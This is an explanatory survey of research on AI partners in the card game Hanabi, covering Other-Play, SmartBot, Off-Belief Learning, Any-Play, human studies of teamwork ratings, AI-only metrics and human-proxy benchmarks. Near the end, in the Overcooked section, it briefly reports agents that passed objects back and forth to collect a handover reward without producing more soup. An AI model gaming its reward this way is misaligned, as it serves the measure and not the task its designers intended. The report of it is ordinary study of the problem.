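- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, and the team gets a hint token back.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team takes its third strike, or when each player has had one more turn after the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, from 0 to 25. Under the published rules a third strike cuts the score to zero, but much of the research lets the team keep its points, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) notes.

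Suppose the red stack has its 1 and the other stacks are empty. Anna can see that Ben holds a red 2, a green 2, a blue 4, a yellow 5 and a white 3. Only the red 2 is playable. If she points out his 2s, he may play the green one and earn the team a strike, so she tells him which card is red.

Ben now knows the colour of that card but not its number. If he can see no red cards in Anna's hand or among the discards, it could be any of nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s or the 5. Going by the hint alone, the chance that it is a 2 is 2/9, or 22%. But Ben also considers why Anna used a token on this card. The most likely reason is that he can play it now, so he plays it, and the score rises from 1 to 2.

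According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason like this in their first game. They have to, because a team can give at most 29 hints and it usually takes two to identify a card completely.

This makes Hanabi a good test of teamwork. Each player needs the other's knowledge, and a good score depends on guessing why the partner did something. Players also cannot chat, so an AI partner cannot win people over with a pleasant manner. But this also makes the game unlike most real teamwork, where people can ask each other what they meant.

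Hanabi teams also score much lower when one player relies on private conventions that the others don't know. One type of learned agent that Bard and colleagues tested averaged 22.7 points with a copy of itself, but teams of agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play, the training method behind one of the two partners in the 2021 study, to prevent such conventions. It relies on Hanabi's colours being interchangeable. Swapping red and blue on every card would not change how hard the game is or how well a good strategy scores. An agent therefore has no reason to give red a special meaning unless its partner does too.

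In ordinary self-play the partner always does, because it is a copy. Other-Play keeps the copy but shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. With r standing for a random relabelling, and r(i) for policy i playing under it, the method can be written as

choose i to maximise E[ V(i, r(i)) ]

Five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, but the effect is easier to follow in a version of the game with only red and blue, which has two. An agent could use a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard your newest card". This code always works when the partner is an exact copy. Under Other-Play, the two players see the colours differently in half the games, so the partner reads half the messages as their opposite. The code becomes useless, and the agent stops using it during training. The rule "play the card that a colour hint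 points to" still works, because the relabelling changes the cards and the hint together.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and measured how they scored with copies of themselves and with one another. The methods used standard self-play with or without Other-Play, and with or without an extra task in which the agent learns to predict whether its cards are playable or safe to discard.

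| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play's relabelling raised cross-play scores a great deal with almost no loss in self-play, but card prediction alone raised them even more. The agent known as "Other-Play" used both, so relabelling accounts for only part of its performance.

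Other-Play removes codes that treat one colour differently from another, but a code that treats all colours alike can still be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this kind of problem is inherent in the method, because several incompatible policies can be equally good by Other-Play's measure and nothing makes separate training runs choose the same one. They suggest that this, rather than imperfect training, may explain why agents trained with Other-Play alone scored over eight points less with one another than with copies of themselves.

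The early results with people were nevertheless encouraging. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 21.0 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its respectable cross-play score was little indication of how badly it would do with people.

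### SmartBot

The other partner in the 2021 study, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules instead of learning how to play. A programmer, Arthur O'Dwyer, wrote them, drawing on conventions common among human players. SmartBot tracks what every player knows about each card and works out what its partner's moves imply. It favours playing cards that its partner doesn't realise it can identify, so the partner doesn't waste a hint on them.

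These deductions assume that the partner also follows SmartBot's rules, and they can be false when it doesn't. Bard and colleagues describe cases where SmartBot concludes that one of its cards cannot be any card in the deck. SmartBot averages about 23 points when it plays with a copy of itself. Siu and colleagues found no earlier tests of SmartBot with people or other kinds of agent.

They chose SmartBot because it had the best self-play score of any rule-based agent, and Other-Play because it had the best cross-play score of any agent. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory they had reasoned that agents that did well with AI partners they hadn't trained with should also do well with people who knew the game. Using cross-play as a proxy for human results depends on the same assumption.

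### Twenty-nine people and 174 games

Twenty-nine adults took part in the study by video call, in sessions of one and a half to two and a half hours. Each received $10, and the top scorer received another $50. After a practice game, each participant played three games with one bot and three with the other, for a total of 174 games. The researchers varied which bot came first and did not tell participants which one they were playing with.

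After every game, participants rated 12 statements, including "I feel comfortable playing with this agent" and "I do not trust the agent", on a scale from 1 to 7. They filled in a workload questionnaire after each set of three games. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two bots.

The participants rated their experience with the game from 1 to 7. The researchers classed the 19 who chose 6 or 7 as experts and the other ten as novices, though the novices could include people who rated themselves as high as 5.

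Scores did not differ significantly between the bots (p = 0.709). If the bots were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71% of the time. Scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second, as people learned.

In the final comparison, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also judged it more reliable, better at Hanabi and better at understanding the game. Only mental workload showed no clear difference. Participants' comments suggest one reason is that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". According to the laboratory's article, another got a headache from the stress, and a third called SmartBot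 dumb but workable.

The article also says that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, which is more than the paper claims. In the ratings after each game, novices rated the two bots about equally. Experts rated SmartBot much as the novices did, but rated Other-Play far lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding.

### How far score and liking came apart

Failing to find a difference in scores is weaker than showing that there is none. The paper's figures for individuals give a rough idea of what the study could have missed. For ten of the 29 people, the totals with the two bots differed by at least 17 points, or 5.7 points per game. If these differences follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 6 points per game, and the margin of error on the average difference is roughly

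2 × 6 / √29 ≈ 2.2 points per game

Either bot could therefore have been two points better than the other without the study detecting it. Two points is a meaningful gap in Hanabi. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website average 17 points, only slightly more than the 15.75 that Hu and colleagues' players reached with Other-Play. A study with the same spread of scores would need about 300 people to have a good chance of showing that two equally good bots are within one point of each other.

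Individual results are better evidence that people's liking can depart from their scores. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. These are striking cases that the researchers picked out, but they are hard to explain if people simply like the partner that helps them score.

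People were still more likely to agree that the team was playing well after a high-scoring game, although the correlation was small (about 0.28). If SmartBot really was a point or two better on average, that could explain a little of its popularity, but surely not all of it.

The experts matter more to how far the result extends. They came with firm expectations about what a hint means. Other-Play violated those expectations, while SmartBot's rules were closer to what the experts already knew. Human players also tend to agree on conventions before a game and discuss mistakes afterwards, which the study did not allow with either bot. TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021) lists the small and skilled group of participants among the study's limitations, and in it Allen warns against extending the result to other games and settings. When Siu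 and colleagues tested both types of bot again in 2025, with a larger group that included many complete beginners, the two received similar teamwork ratings, which fits the ratings the novices had given in 2021. Siu and colleagues still had reason to worry about the experts' reaction, since experts are often the first to use a new AI system at work.

A comparison of two bots also cannot show that people dislike learned agents in general. SmartBot and Other-Play differ in their conventions, their typical mistakes and their assumptions about a partner, and any of these could have caused the preference. A later study by Attig and colleagues found the same pattern with two different bots. A rule-based bot modelled on human play scored 3.7 on a six-point scale of how cooperative a partner seemed, close to the 4.1 for human partners, while a learned bot scored 2.4. But the learned bot had trained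 with that one rule-based bot as its partner, which usually produces agents that play badly with anyone else, so its low rating is weak evidence of what a better-trained agent could achieve.

Siu and colleagues suggested remedies, such as blocking obvious mistakes or penalising, during training, moves that damage trust. These would not help if people objected to learned partners as such. The study did not establish whether people would prefer at least some learned agents to a rule-based one, but the same group found in 2025 that they could.

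## Hanabi in 2025: which AI-only metrics predict people's ratings

The 2021 study left the researchers without an easy way to predict which AI partner people would prefer. Their first candidate was an agent's score in cross-play with agents made by other methods. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) formally defined this score and ended by asking whether it predicts human preference better than older tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Allen works, called it the best predictor of how well an AI would do with people, but added that this was still a hypothesis.

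In 2025 Siu and colleagues tested how well that score, and nine other metrics that need no people, predict teamwork ratings.

### Twenty agents, then eight

The researchers gathered about 20 publicly available Hanabi agents, counting variants separately. Some follow hand-written rules, one searches ahead, and most learned by reinforcement learning. The set had no agents that imitate people because nobody had released such models. Every agent played 125 games with every other agent and with itself, all on a single computer, and the researchers computed the metrics from these games.

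Testing all 20 with people would have taken too many participants. The researchers chose eight agents whose metrics covered a wide range:

- three rule-based bots, namely SmartBot, HolmesBot (from the same programmer) and RandomBot, which picks any legal move at random
- Other-Play, which people had disliked in 2021
- Any-Play, the method that Lucas and Allen introduced
- three levels of Off-Belief Learning (levels 1, 2 and 4)

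Each of the 241 participants played with two of the eight agents, chosen and ordered at random. This gave 482 teamwork ratings, about 60 per agent, and 1,446 scored games, compared with 174 in 2021.

### Off-Belief Learning

The results depend heavily on how the Off-Belief agents learned to play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, wanted an agent that plays as well as possible without relying on any convention. Their method trains the agent on a peculiar pair of assumptions. All past moves, including its partner's, came from a fixed policy π0, which at first picks moves at random. All future moves will come from the policy it is now learning, π1. At each turn the agent therefore chooses the move a that maximises

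E[ future score, if it plays a and everyone then follows π1 ]

where the average runs over the hidden cards that would be likely if π0 had made all the moves so far.

The effect is clearest in a small game from the same paper. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. She can quit, which earns the pair 1 point. She can signal with a light bulb, which loses no points. Or she can remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses 5 points. Bob then either quits, which earns 0.5 points, or guesses, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

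Agents trained by self-play learn to signal the pet with the light. In some runs "on" comes to mean cat and in others dog, so two agents from separate runs score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. An Off-Belief agent playing Bob treats the light as a random action that is equally likely with either pet. Guessing would then earn (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average, so Bob would quit for 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from quitting, and −5 + 10 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, as does every other agent trained this way.

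The assumption about how Bob will act in the future matters just as much. An agent that expected him to act at random from now on would see no point in showing him the pet and would quit.

In Hanabi, this first version of the agent, called level 1, uses only the literal information in hints. Suppose it takes Ben's place in the earlier example, holding one card it knows is red. A partner moving at random could have pointed out that card whether or not it was playable, so the chance that it is playable stays at 22%. The agent would wait for a second hint. Hu and colleagues found that the agent knew both the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards it played.

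Level 2 repeats the training with level 1 as π0. A level 2 agent treats a hint as coming from a player who shares useful facts, so a hinted card is more likely to be playable. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and each further level adds another step of reasoning about the partner. In theory the result doesn't depend on the random seed, so separately trained agents should learn the same habits.

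Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with a behavioural clone that had learned from people's games on a website. They compared them with an Other-Play agent that used the same kind of neural network:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
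| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

When paired with the clone, even level 1 scores five points more than Other-Play, though it scores over three points less in self-play. Hu and colleagues judged from this that Off-Belief agents would probably do much better than Other-Play with real people.

### Any-Play

Lucas and Allen took nearly the opposite approach. They gave the agent a training partner with many different habits, instead of keeping the agent from learning arbitrary ones.

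Training involves two agents. At the start of each game the first, the *specialiser*, receives a secret number z between 1 and N, where N was 16 or 64 in the main experiments. The second, the *accommodator*, has to work out the number from how its partner plays. Both agents earn

points in the game + λ × log q(z)

where q(z) is the probability that the accommodator gives to the correct number, and λ sets how much the guessing matters. With 16 numbers and no evidence, q is 1/16 and its natural logarithm is −2.77. If the accommodator becomes 90% sure of the right number, the logarithm rises to −0.11. The specialiser can help by playing differently for each number, so it develops a range of recognisable styles, and the accommodator learns to play with all of them. Only the accommodator goes on to play with strangers.

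Lucas and Allen tested Any-Play in a pool of 128 trained agents from nine methods, which played almost 41 million games. The version of Any-Play that also learned to predict its own cards averaged 14.2 points with agents from other methods, the best result in the pool. The comparable Other-Play agents averaged 13.1. Off-Belief agents came last with 5.2, although they had the best scores with one another (24.2).

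A developer who used this test to choose a partner for people would have rejected Off-Belief Learning first. But the result depends heavily on the pool. Most of its members came from closely related training methods, and many used conventions that an Off-Belief agent would not interpret correctly. In Siu and colleagues' pool, which included rule-based bots and several Off-Belief levels, the level 4 agent averaged 13.5 with agents of other kinds. Lucas and Allen warn against comparing such scores across pools and point out that a researcher could bias a pool towards a favoured method.

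### Entropy, coordination and blunders

Siu and colleagues used three kinds of AI-only metric. The first kind includes the self-play score and the two cross-play scores defined earlier. The other two kinds measure how an agent behaves, regardless of its score.

*Action entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible moves. If p(a) is the share of its turns on which it makes move a, then

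H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

A two-player game has 20 possible moves: five cards to play, five to discard, and ten hints. An agent that always made the same move would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 equally often would have an entropy of log 20, about 3.00. RandomBot's is 2.91, slightly below the maximum because some moves are illegal at times, such as hinting without a token. HolmesBot's entropy of 2.56 corresponds to about 13 equally common moves.

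*Action-response entropy* applies the same idea to pairs of moves, an agent's action a and its partner's next action b:

H(A, B) = −Σ p(a, b) log p(a, b)

It is higher when the agent and its partner go through many different exchanges than when a few, such as "hint at the 1s, then play the newest card", make up most of the game.

*Instantaneous coordination* measures how much an agent's move reveals about what its partner will do next:

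I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Suppose an agent gives a hint on half of its turns, and the partner plays a card after 80% of the hints but after only 20% of the other moves. The coordination is then 0.19. It would be log 2, or 0.69, if the partner played after every hint and never otherwise, and 0 if the partner ignored the hints. The formula does not distinguish a sensible response from an arbitrary code, so two copies of an agent that use a red hint to mean "discard your newest card" can score as highly as two players who understand each other's intentions.

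*Context independence* comes from research on languages that AI agents invent, where it measures how consistently each word goes with one meaning. For each meaning c in a set of size |C|, let v be the word that most strongly indicates it. Then

CI = (1/|C|) × Σ p(v given c) × p(c given v)

Siu and colleagues adapted this to Hanabi, where hints can be thought of as the words and the moves they call for as the meanings. Suppose an agent uses a red hint for 60% of its signals to play the newest card, and half of its red hints carry that meaning. This meaning then contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the sum. A perfectly consistent code would score 1.

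The last three metrics come from game theory. A *dominated* move is one that leaves a player worse off than another available move whatever the others do, and a *dominant* move is at least as good as any other. Looking only one move ahead, the researchers counted how often an agent

- discards a card it knows to be playable,
- plays a card it knows to be unplayable, and
- plays a card it knows to be playable.

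Each count is a share of the agent's turns. In the earlier example, if Anna points out Ben's red card and then his 2s, he knows he holds the red 2. Playing it earns a point, while discarding it gives up that point for a hint token. The discard can occasionally make sense, for instance when his partner holds a copy and the team badly needs a token.

The eight agents compare as follows, according to Siu and colleagues:

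| Metric | Off-Belief 1 | Off-Belief 2 | Off-Belief 4 | Other-Play | Any-Play | SmartBot | HolmesBot | RandomBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 1.2 |
| Cross-play, other methods | 12.5 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Action entropy | 2.76 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 2.74 | 2.65 | 2.73 | 2.56 | 2.91 |
| Action-response entropy | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 4.69 | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.11 |
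| Instantaneous coordination | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Context independence | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| Discards a known playable card | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Plays a known unplayable card | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Plays a known playable card | 13.1% | 11.9% | 10.6% | 10.9% | 9.7% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

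Some of these numbers reflect how long the games lasted more than how the agents chose their moves. Early defeats leave RandomBot and HolmesBot few chances to play a known unplayable card, and Siu and colleagues think these defeats also explain the two bots' low action-response entropy. Context independence barely differs between agents. RandomBot, whose hints mean nothing, scores 0.101, and the Off-Belief agents score 0.103 or 0.104.

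### Correlations with the teamwork rating

People rated the Off-Belief agents highly. They gave low ratings to Other-Play and Any-Play, the two agents that scored best in cross-play with other methods. This result counts against the hypothesis that such scores predict people's ratings.

The researchers then correlated each metric with the teamwork ratings, once with RandomBot and once without it. A correlation of 0 means that a fitted line is no help in predicting the ratings, and 1 or −1 means that it predicts them perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that the fit accounts for. Three of the results show how much depends on RandomBot:

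| Compared with the teamwork rating | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot | Share of variation, with | Share of variation, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coordination (fitted with a curve) | 0.517 | 0.332 | 27% | 11% |
| Cross-play, other methods | 0.370 | 0.047 | 14% | 0.2% |
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.350 | 0.203 | 12% | 4% |

According to the paper's summary, the human-AI team's score predicts people's preferences less well than measures of action diversity, dominated and dominant moves, and the ability to team with other AIs. But cross-play with other methods is a better predictor than the human-AI score only when RandomBot is included, and then only slightly. If RandomBot is excluded, cross-play predicts almost nothing, while the human-AI score keeps a modest correlation. Self-play also predicts preferences better than the human-AI score only when RandomBot is included.

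RandomBot has this much influence because its self-play score is 1.2, while the other seven agents score between 20.7 and 24.2. Any line through all eight mostly reflects the obvious fact that people dislike a partner that plays nonsense. RandomBot has some relevance to training because a learning agent begins by acting more or less at random, but the game score is already enough to train an agent out of that. Developers need help choosing among competent agents, and the column without RandomBot is the one to use for that choice.

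The correlation between action entropy and people's ratings even changes sign when RandomBot is excluded. With all eight agents, it is negative because RandomBot has the highest entropy and people rated it poorly. Among the other seven, it is positive because the well-liked Off-Belief agents have the highest entropy. A developer relying on this correlation would train agents to use fewer kinds of move if RandomBot were included and more if it were excluded.

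The correlation for action-response entropy weakens less when RandomBot is excluded, though the paper gives two values for the correlation without it, 0.233 in the main table and 0.322 in an appendix. The smaller value is barely above the 0.203 for the human-AI score.

That comparison also puts the score at a slight disadvantage, because each participant's score comes from just three games, in which the luck of the cards matters a good deal, while the AI-only metrics are averages over many games. Random noise in a measure lowers its correlation with anything else. Using each agent's average score across all its human partners would make the comparison fairer.

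### Seven competent agents

An AI-only metric has one value per agent, so the 482 ratings provide only eight data points for testing whether the metric predicts people's ratings, or seven without RandomBot. More participants would make each agent's average rating more precise but would not add data points.

Three of those seven agents, the Off-Belief agents, also share a training method. In the table of metrics, these three have the highest action entropy and action-response entropy of the seven, and the lowest coordination and context independence. If people like Off-Belief agents for any reason, all four metrics will correlate with the ratings. The reason might be diverse play, but it might equally be that their hints can be taken literally, which none of the metrics measures directly.

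Chance could also produce some of these matches. A random metric would rank those three agents together at the top or bottom of the seven about 6% of the time (2 chances in 35). With ten independent random metrics, the probability that at least one would do so is about 44%. Several of the metrics here come from the same counts of moves, so they are not independent, and four matches are weaker evidence than they appear.

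Other-Play and the level 4 Off-Belief agent score almost the same on these metrics, yet people rated one low and the other high. Their self-play scores are 23.9 and 24.2, their coordination 0.36 and 0.33, and their action-response entropy 4.69 and 4.73. They discard known playable cards at similarly low rates and play them about equally often. No smooth formula built from these metrics could easily explain such a large difference in ratings. The human clone in the earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues did clearly separate the two methods, but Siu and colleagues had no such clone to include.

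The strongest correlation, for instantaneous coordination, has a further advantage because the researchers fitted it with a curve and the other metrics with straight lines. A curve can bend to follow the points, so it always fits at least as well as a line. With a flexible enough curve, every metric that gives each agent a different value would tie for first place, because the curve could pass through all eight agents' average ratings.

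People's ratings might plausibly be highest for agents with middling scores on this metric, because a partner whose moves have no bearing on yours is useless and one that expects a fixed response to every move is exhausting. RandomBot scores 0.02, the Off-Belief agents score between 0.16 and 0.33, and the rest score 0.36 or higher. The data fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the simpler one that people dislike RandomBot and like Off-Belief agents.

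The finding about bad discards sounds the most practical, but the size of the effect is an extrapolation. Siu and colleagues report that the teamwork rating falls by about 9 points for each additional 1% of turns on which an agent discards a card it knows to be playable. The rating adds up six answers on seven-point scales, so 9 points is a quarter of its 36-point range. Apart from RandomBot, the agents made such discards on 0 to 0.5% of their turns, which at that rate implies a difference of at most 4.5 points. RandomBot made them on 4.1%, which implies a drop of 37 points, more than the scale allows. The direction is believable, since Hanabi players get annoyed when a partner throws away a good card after two hints.

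### Blending the metrics into a reward

Since no single metric predicts ratings well, Siu and colleagues propose blending several into the reward that an agent trains on. In its simplest form the reward would be

points in the game + w1 × m1 + w2 × m2 + …

where each m is an AI-only metric and each w is a weight, negative for behaviour that people dislike. The researchers doubt that one blend would serve every task. The blunder rates, for example, are specific to Hanabi, and someone would have to work out afresh what counts as an obvious blunder in a kitchen or a cockpit.

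Their study shows which existing agents people liked and how those agents differ. It does not test the proposal, because they trained no agent on such a reward. It therefore leaves open whether people would like an agent more if training changed one of its metrics, and the agents' own numbers give reasons to doubt that they would.

A penalty for discarding known playable cards would have almost nothing to correct. Other-Play discards such cards on only 0.1% of its turns, and people still gave it a low rating. Rewarding an agent for playing cards it knows to be playable could make it too cautious, since it would gain by waiting for a second hint before every play. The level 1 Off-Belief agent makes such plays most often, and its self-play score is two to three points below those of levels 2 and 4. Rewarding action entropy would encourage random moves, and rewarding coordination would encourage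 an agent to develop a private code with its training partner, which Off-Belief Learning was meant to prevent. Rewarding a middling level of coordination would avoid the worst of this, but the estimate of that level comes from a curve fitted to only eight agents.

Researchers could test the blend directly by training several agents with the game score alone and several with the blend, keeping everything else the same. New participants would then play with both kinds of agent without knowing which was which. The blend would have worked if ratings rose and scores held steady. If the metrics improved but the ratings did not, the correlations would have reflected some other property of the original agents.

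### Work since 2025

No published study appears to have carried out this test by early December 2026. The closest is *Beyond Partner Diversity*, which uses a blended reward in Overcooked to train a varied pool of teams:

reward = game reward + λ1 × influence + λ2 × diversity

The influence term resembles instantaneous coordination but is tied to useful events. One network uses the state of the kitchen to predict the chance that a teammate will soon take the action that would change the situation most. A second network makes the same prediction but also takes the agent's latest action as input. If the agent puts a dish on the counter and this raises the predicted chance from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.2. The diversity term gives a larger reward for actions that are rare among the other teams in the pool. The final agent then trains with members of this pool and receives a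 bonus when its team's play comes to resemble that of the pool's better teams.

The method improved team performance over competing methods in tests that included 30 people, who played in teams of two people and one AI. This is encouraging for blended rewards in general, but it doesn't show whether correlations with human ratings are a good way to choose the components, because the researchers chose theirs to help agents discover teamwork. They also tried rewarding agents directly for handing objects to each other. Some agents then passed objects back and forth, which raised the reward without producing more soup.

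*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one agent in a Hanabi pair a different kind of extra goal, which is to follow a convention common among players, such as prioritizing hints about 5s so that the partner doesn't discard them. The designers took the convention from existing practice, so this work also doesn't test whether metrics predict people's ratings.

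A newer metric comes closer to what may distinguish the Off-Belief agents. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much a player gets out of a partner's moves beyond their literal content. For every card played, they calculate the probability that it would fail, using only the literal hints and the visible cards. Then

convention gap = average calculated probability of failure − actual failure rate

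Based on the literal information alone, Ben's red card had a 7/9 (78%) chance of failing. If players in his position failed only 8% of the time, the gap for those plays would be 70 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games with a fair shuffle, the gap is zero if the partner's choices convey only their literal content and the player acts only on the record of the game.

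Human pairs had a gap of 26.2 points. Among Off-Belief agents, it rose steadily from 1.6 at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Based on the literal information alone, the cards that level 5 agents played had a 24.1% chance of failing, compared with 7.8% at level 1. But only about 2% of the level 5 agents' plays failed, compared with 6% at level 1.

The metric can also be computed from games with people. In recordings of people playing with three rule-based agents, the cards people played appeared to have a 38% to 41% chance of failing, whichever agent they played with. People failed much less often than this with the two agents that choose hints by considering what the person will do next. With the third, which just gives informative hints, they failed on 34.4% of plays, a gap of only 6.2 points.

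Fukushima and colleagues propose the gap as a diagnostic and do not use it as a reward. A larger gap doesn't always mean better teamwork, and an agent that plays only cards it is certain of has a gap of zero however good its partner's hints are. They also recommend measuring the gap in games with people, because games between AIs can give quite different results. In their simulated games between rule-based agents, the gap was −0.6 points.

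## A Hanabi benchmark that replaces human partners with trained imitations

Siu and colleagues needed 241 people to compare eight Hanabi agents. Testing a ninth agent would require new participants, who might be better or worse players than the original ones. Several research groups had tested with clones of human players instead, but they kept the clones and the recordings private. Other groups could not test their own agents with the clone that showed a clear difference between Off-Belief Learning and Other-Play in 2021.

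In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained four human proxies to stand in for human partners, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Other researchers can test their agents with these proxies over the internet. In an optional second part of the challenge, agents predict the moves that people made in recorded games.

### From recordings to a playing partner

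The recordings cover 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi together. The players all use the H-group conventions, a written system that the site's community teaches to newcomers. For example, a player who has to discard does so with the oldest card that no hint has touched. A hint that touches this card may mean "keep it", while a hint that touches only other cards means "play one of these".

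Each proxy began as a behavioural clone, a neural network with a memory that followed each game from one player's seat. The clones predicted people well but played badly, especially with three players. Further training with reinforcement learning fixed this:

| Proxy | Clone's average score with copies | Clone's games scoring zero | Finished proxy's average score | Finished proxy's games scoring zero |
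|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 19.6 | 11.4% | 22.6 | 0.10% |
| Two players, second | 19.0 | 17.7% | 23.0 | 0.04% |
| Three players, first | 5.2 | 75.8% | 20.9 | 0.34% |
| Three players, second | 7.3 | 66.0% | 21.2 | 0.20% |

One odd move can put a clone in a situation that is rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another odd move. In this challenge a third strike cuts the score to zero, so a few such moves ruin a game. The recordings also contain no games with a score of zero, so the clone has few examples of how people play when close to losing. The three-player clones had less than half as many games to learn from as the two-player clones, and 30 possible moves instead of 20.

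In the second stage, each proxy played five billion steps with copies of itself. Ordinary self-play would have let it drift towards private conventions, so Dizdarević and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the clone. Training minimised

loss = (1 − λ) × L(game) + λ × KL(clone, proxy)

L(game) is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which favours moves that lead to more points. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and it was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies. KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much worse the proxy's probabilities predict the clone's moves than the clone's own probabilities do. If c(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the clone and the proxy give to move a in the same situation, then

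KL(clone, proxy) = Σ c(a) log [ c(a) / p(a) ]

Suppose the clone is equally likely to play a card or discard it. A proxy with the same probabilities gets no penalty, while one that plays the card only 1% of the time gets a penalty of 1.61. If instead the clone plays the card 1% of the time and the proxy plays it half the time, the penalty is only 0.64. The penalty is therefore larger when a proxy drops a human habit than when it picks up a new one.

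This approach had already proved useful in Diplomacy, a board game in which players compete for territory but need allies. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for the version without conversation, where players can show their intentions only through their moves, much as in Hanabi. The agent learned to win while staying close to a clone of human players. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two Hanabi agents built with human data, which played with unfamiliar people under random usernames. On average, the agents scored higher than human experts with over 500 hours of experience did in the same position. But the groups were small, and experts still did better when their partner was another expert.

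To see what the penalty contributes, Dizdarević and colleagues took one two-player clone and repeated the second stage with eight different weights. Four of them show the pattern:

| Weight λ | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.20 | 36.4% | 0% | 63% |
| 0.70 | 23.3% | 2.3% | 67% |

The clone predicted 67% of human moves. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got rid of the zero scores but halved the agent's accuracy at predicting human moves, and the agent then played badly with the clone it had started from. With a very strong penalty, the agent kept some of the clone's fragility. Intermediate penalty weights gave the best play and lost little accuracy.

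### Evidence that the proxies play like people

The finished proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in two-player games that they had not trained on, and about 44% in three-player games. The clones did slightly better, at 67% and 51%. Several moves are often reasonable, and the person's actual move was among a two-player proxy's top two choices 82% of the time and its top four 95% of the time.

The proxies also play well with the clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points when playing with copies of itself and 18.9 with two finished proxies. An agent that started from the same clone but trained without the penalty averaged 6.9 with the same two proxies.

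Dizdarević and colleagues then compared people and proxies on two measures. The first is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available. People did so on 47% of turns in the two-player recordings, and the two proxies on 45% and 48%. The second is how much a player knows from hints about the cards they play, on a scale from 0 (neither colour nor number) to 1 (both). People scored 0.44 and the proxies 0.43 and 0.44. The three-player figures were similarly close. The researchers also went through one game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-group conventions. Many of the mistakes looked human, such as applying a real convention in the wrong situation.

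These results make it likely that the proxies learned the community's main conventions, but some of the agreement comes from how they were built. The penalty keeps a proxy's choices close to the clone's, so it would be surprising if the two predicted people very differently or played badly together. The two statistics are independent of the penalty, but they don't measure what the hints mean, so two players who hint equally often but mean opposite things would get the same score for hinting.

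A proxy's memory lets it respond when an unfamiliar partner does something strange, but its training recordings contain few examples of how a person would respond. A person might stop trusting the partner's hints, or give up on the partnership, as some participants did with Other-Play in 2021.

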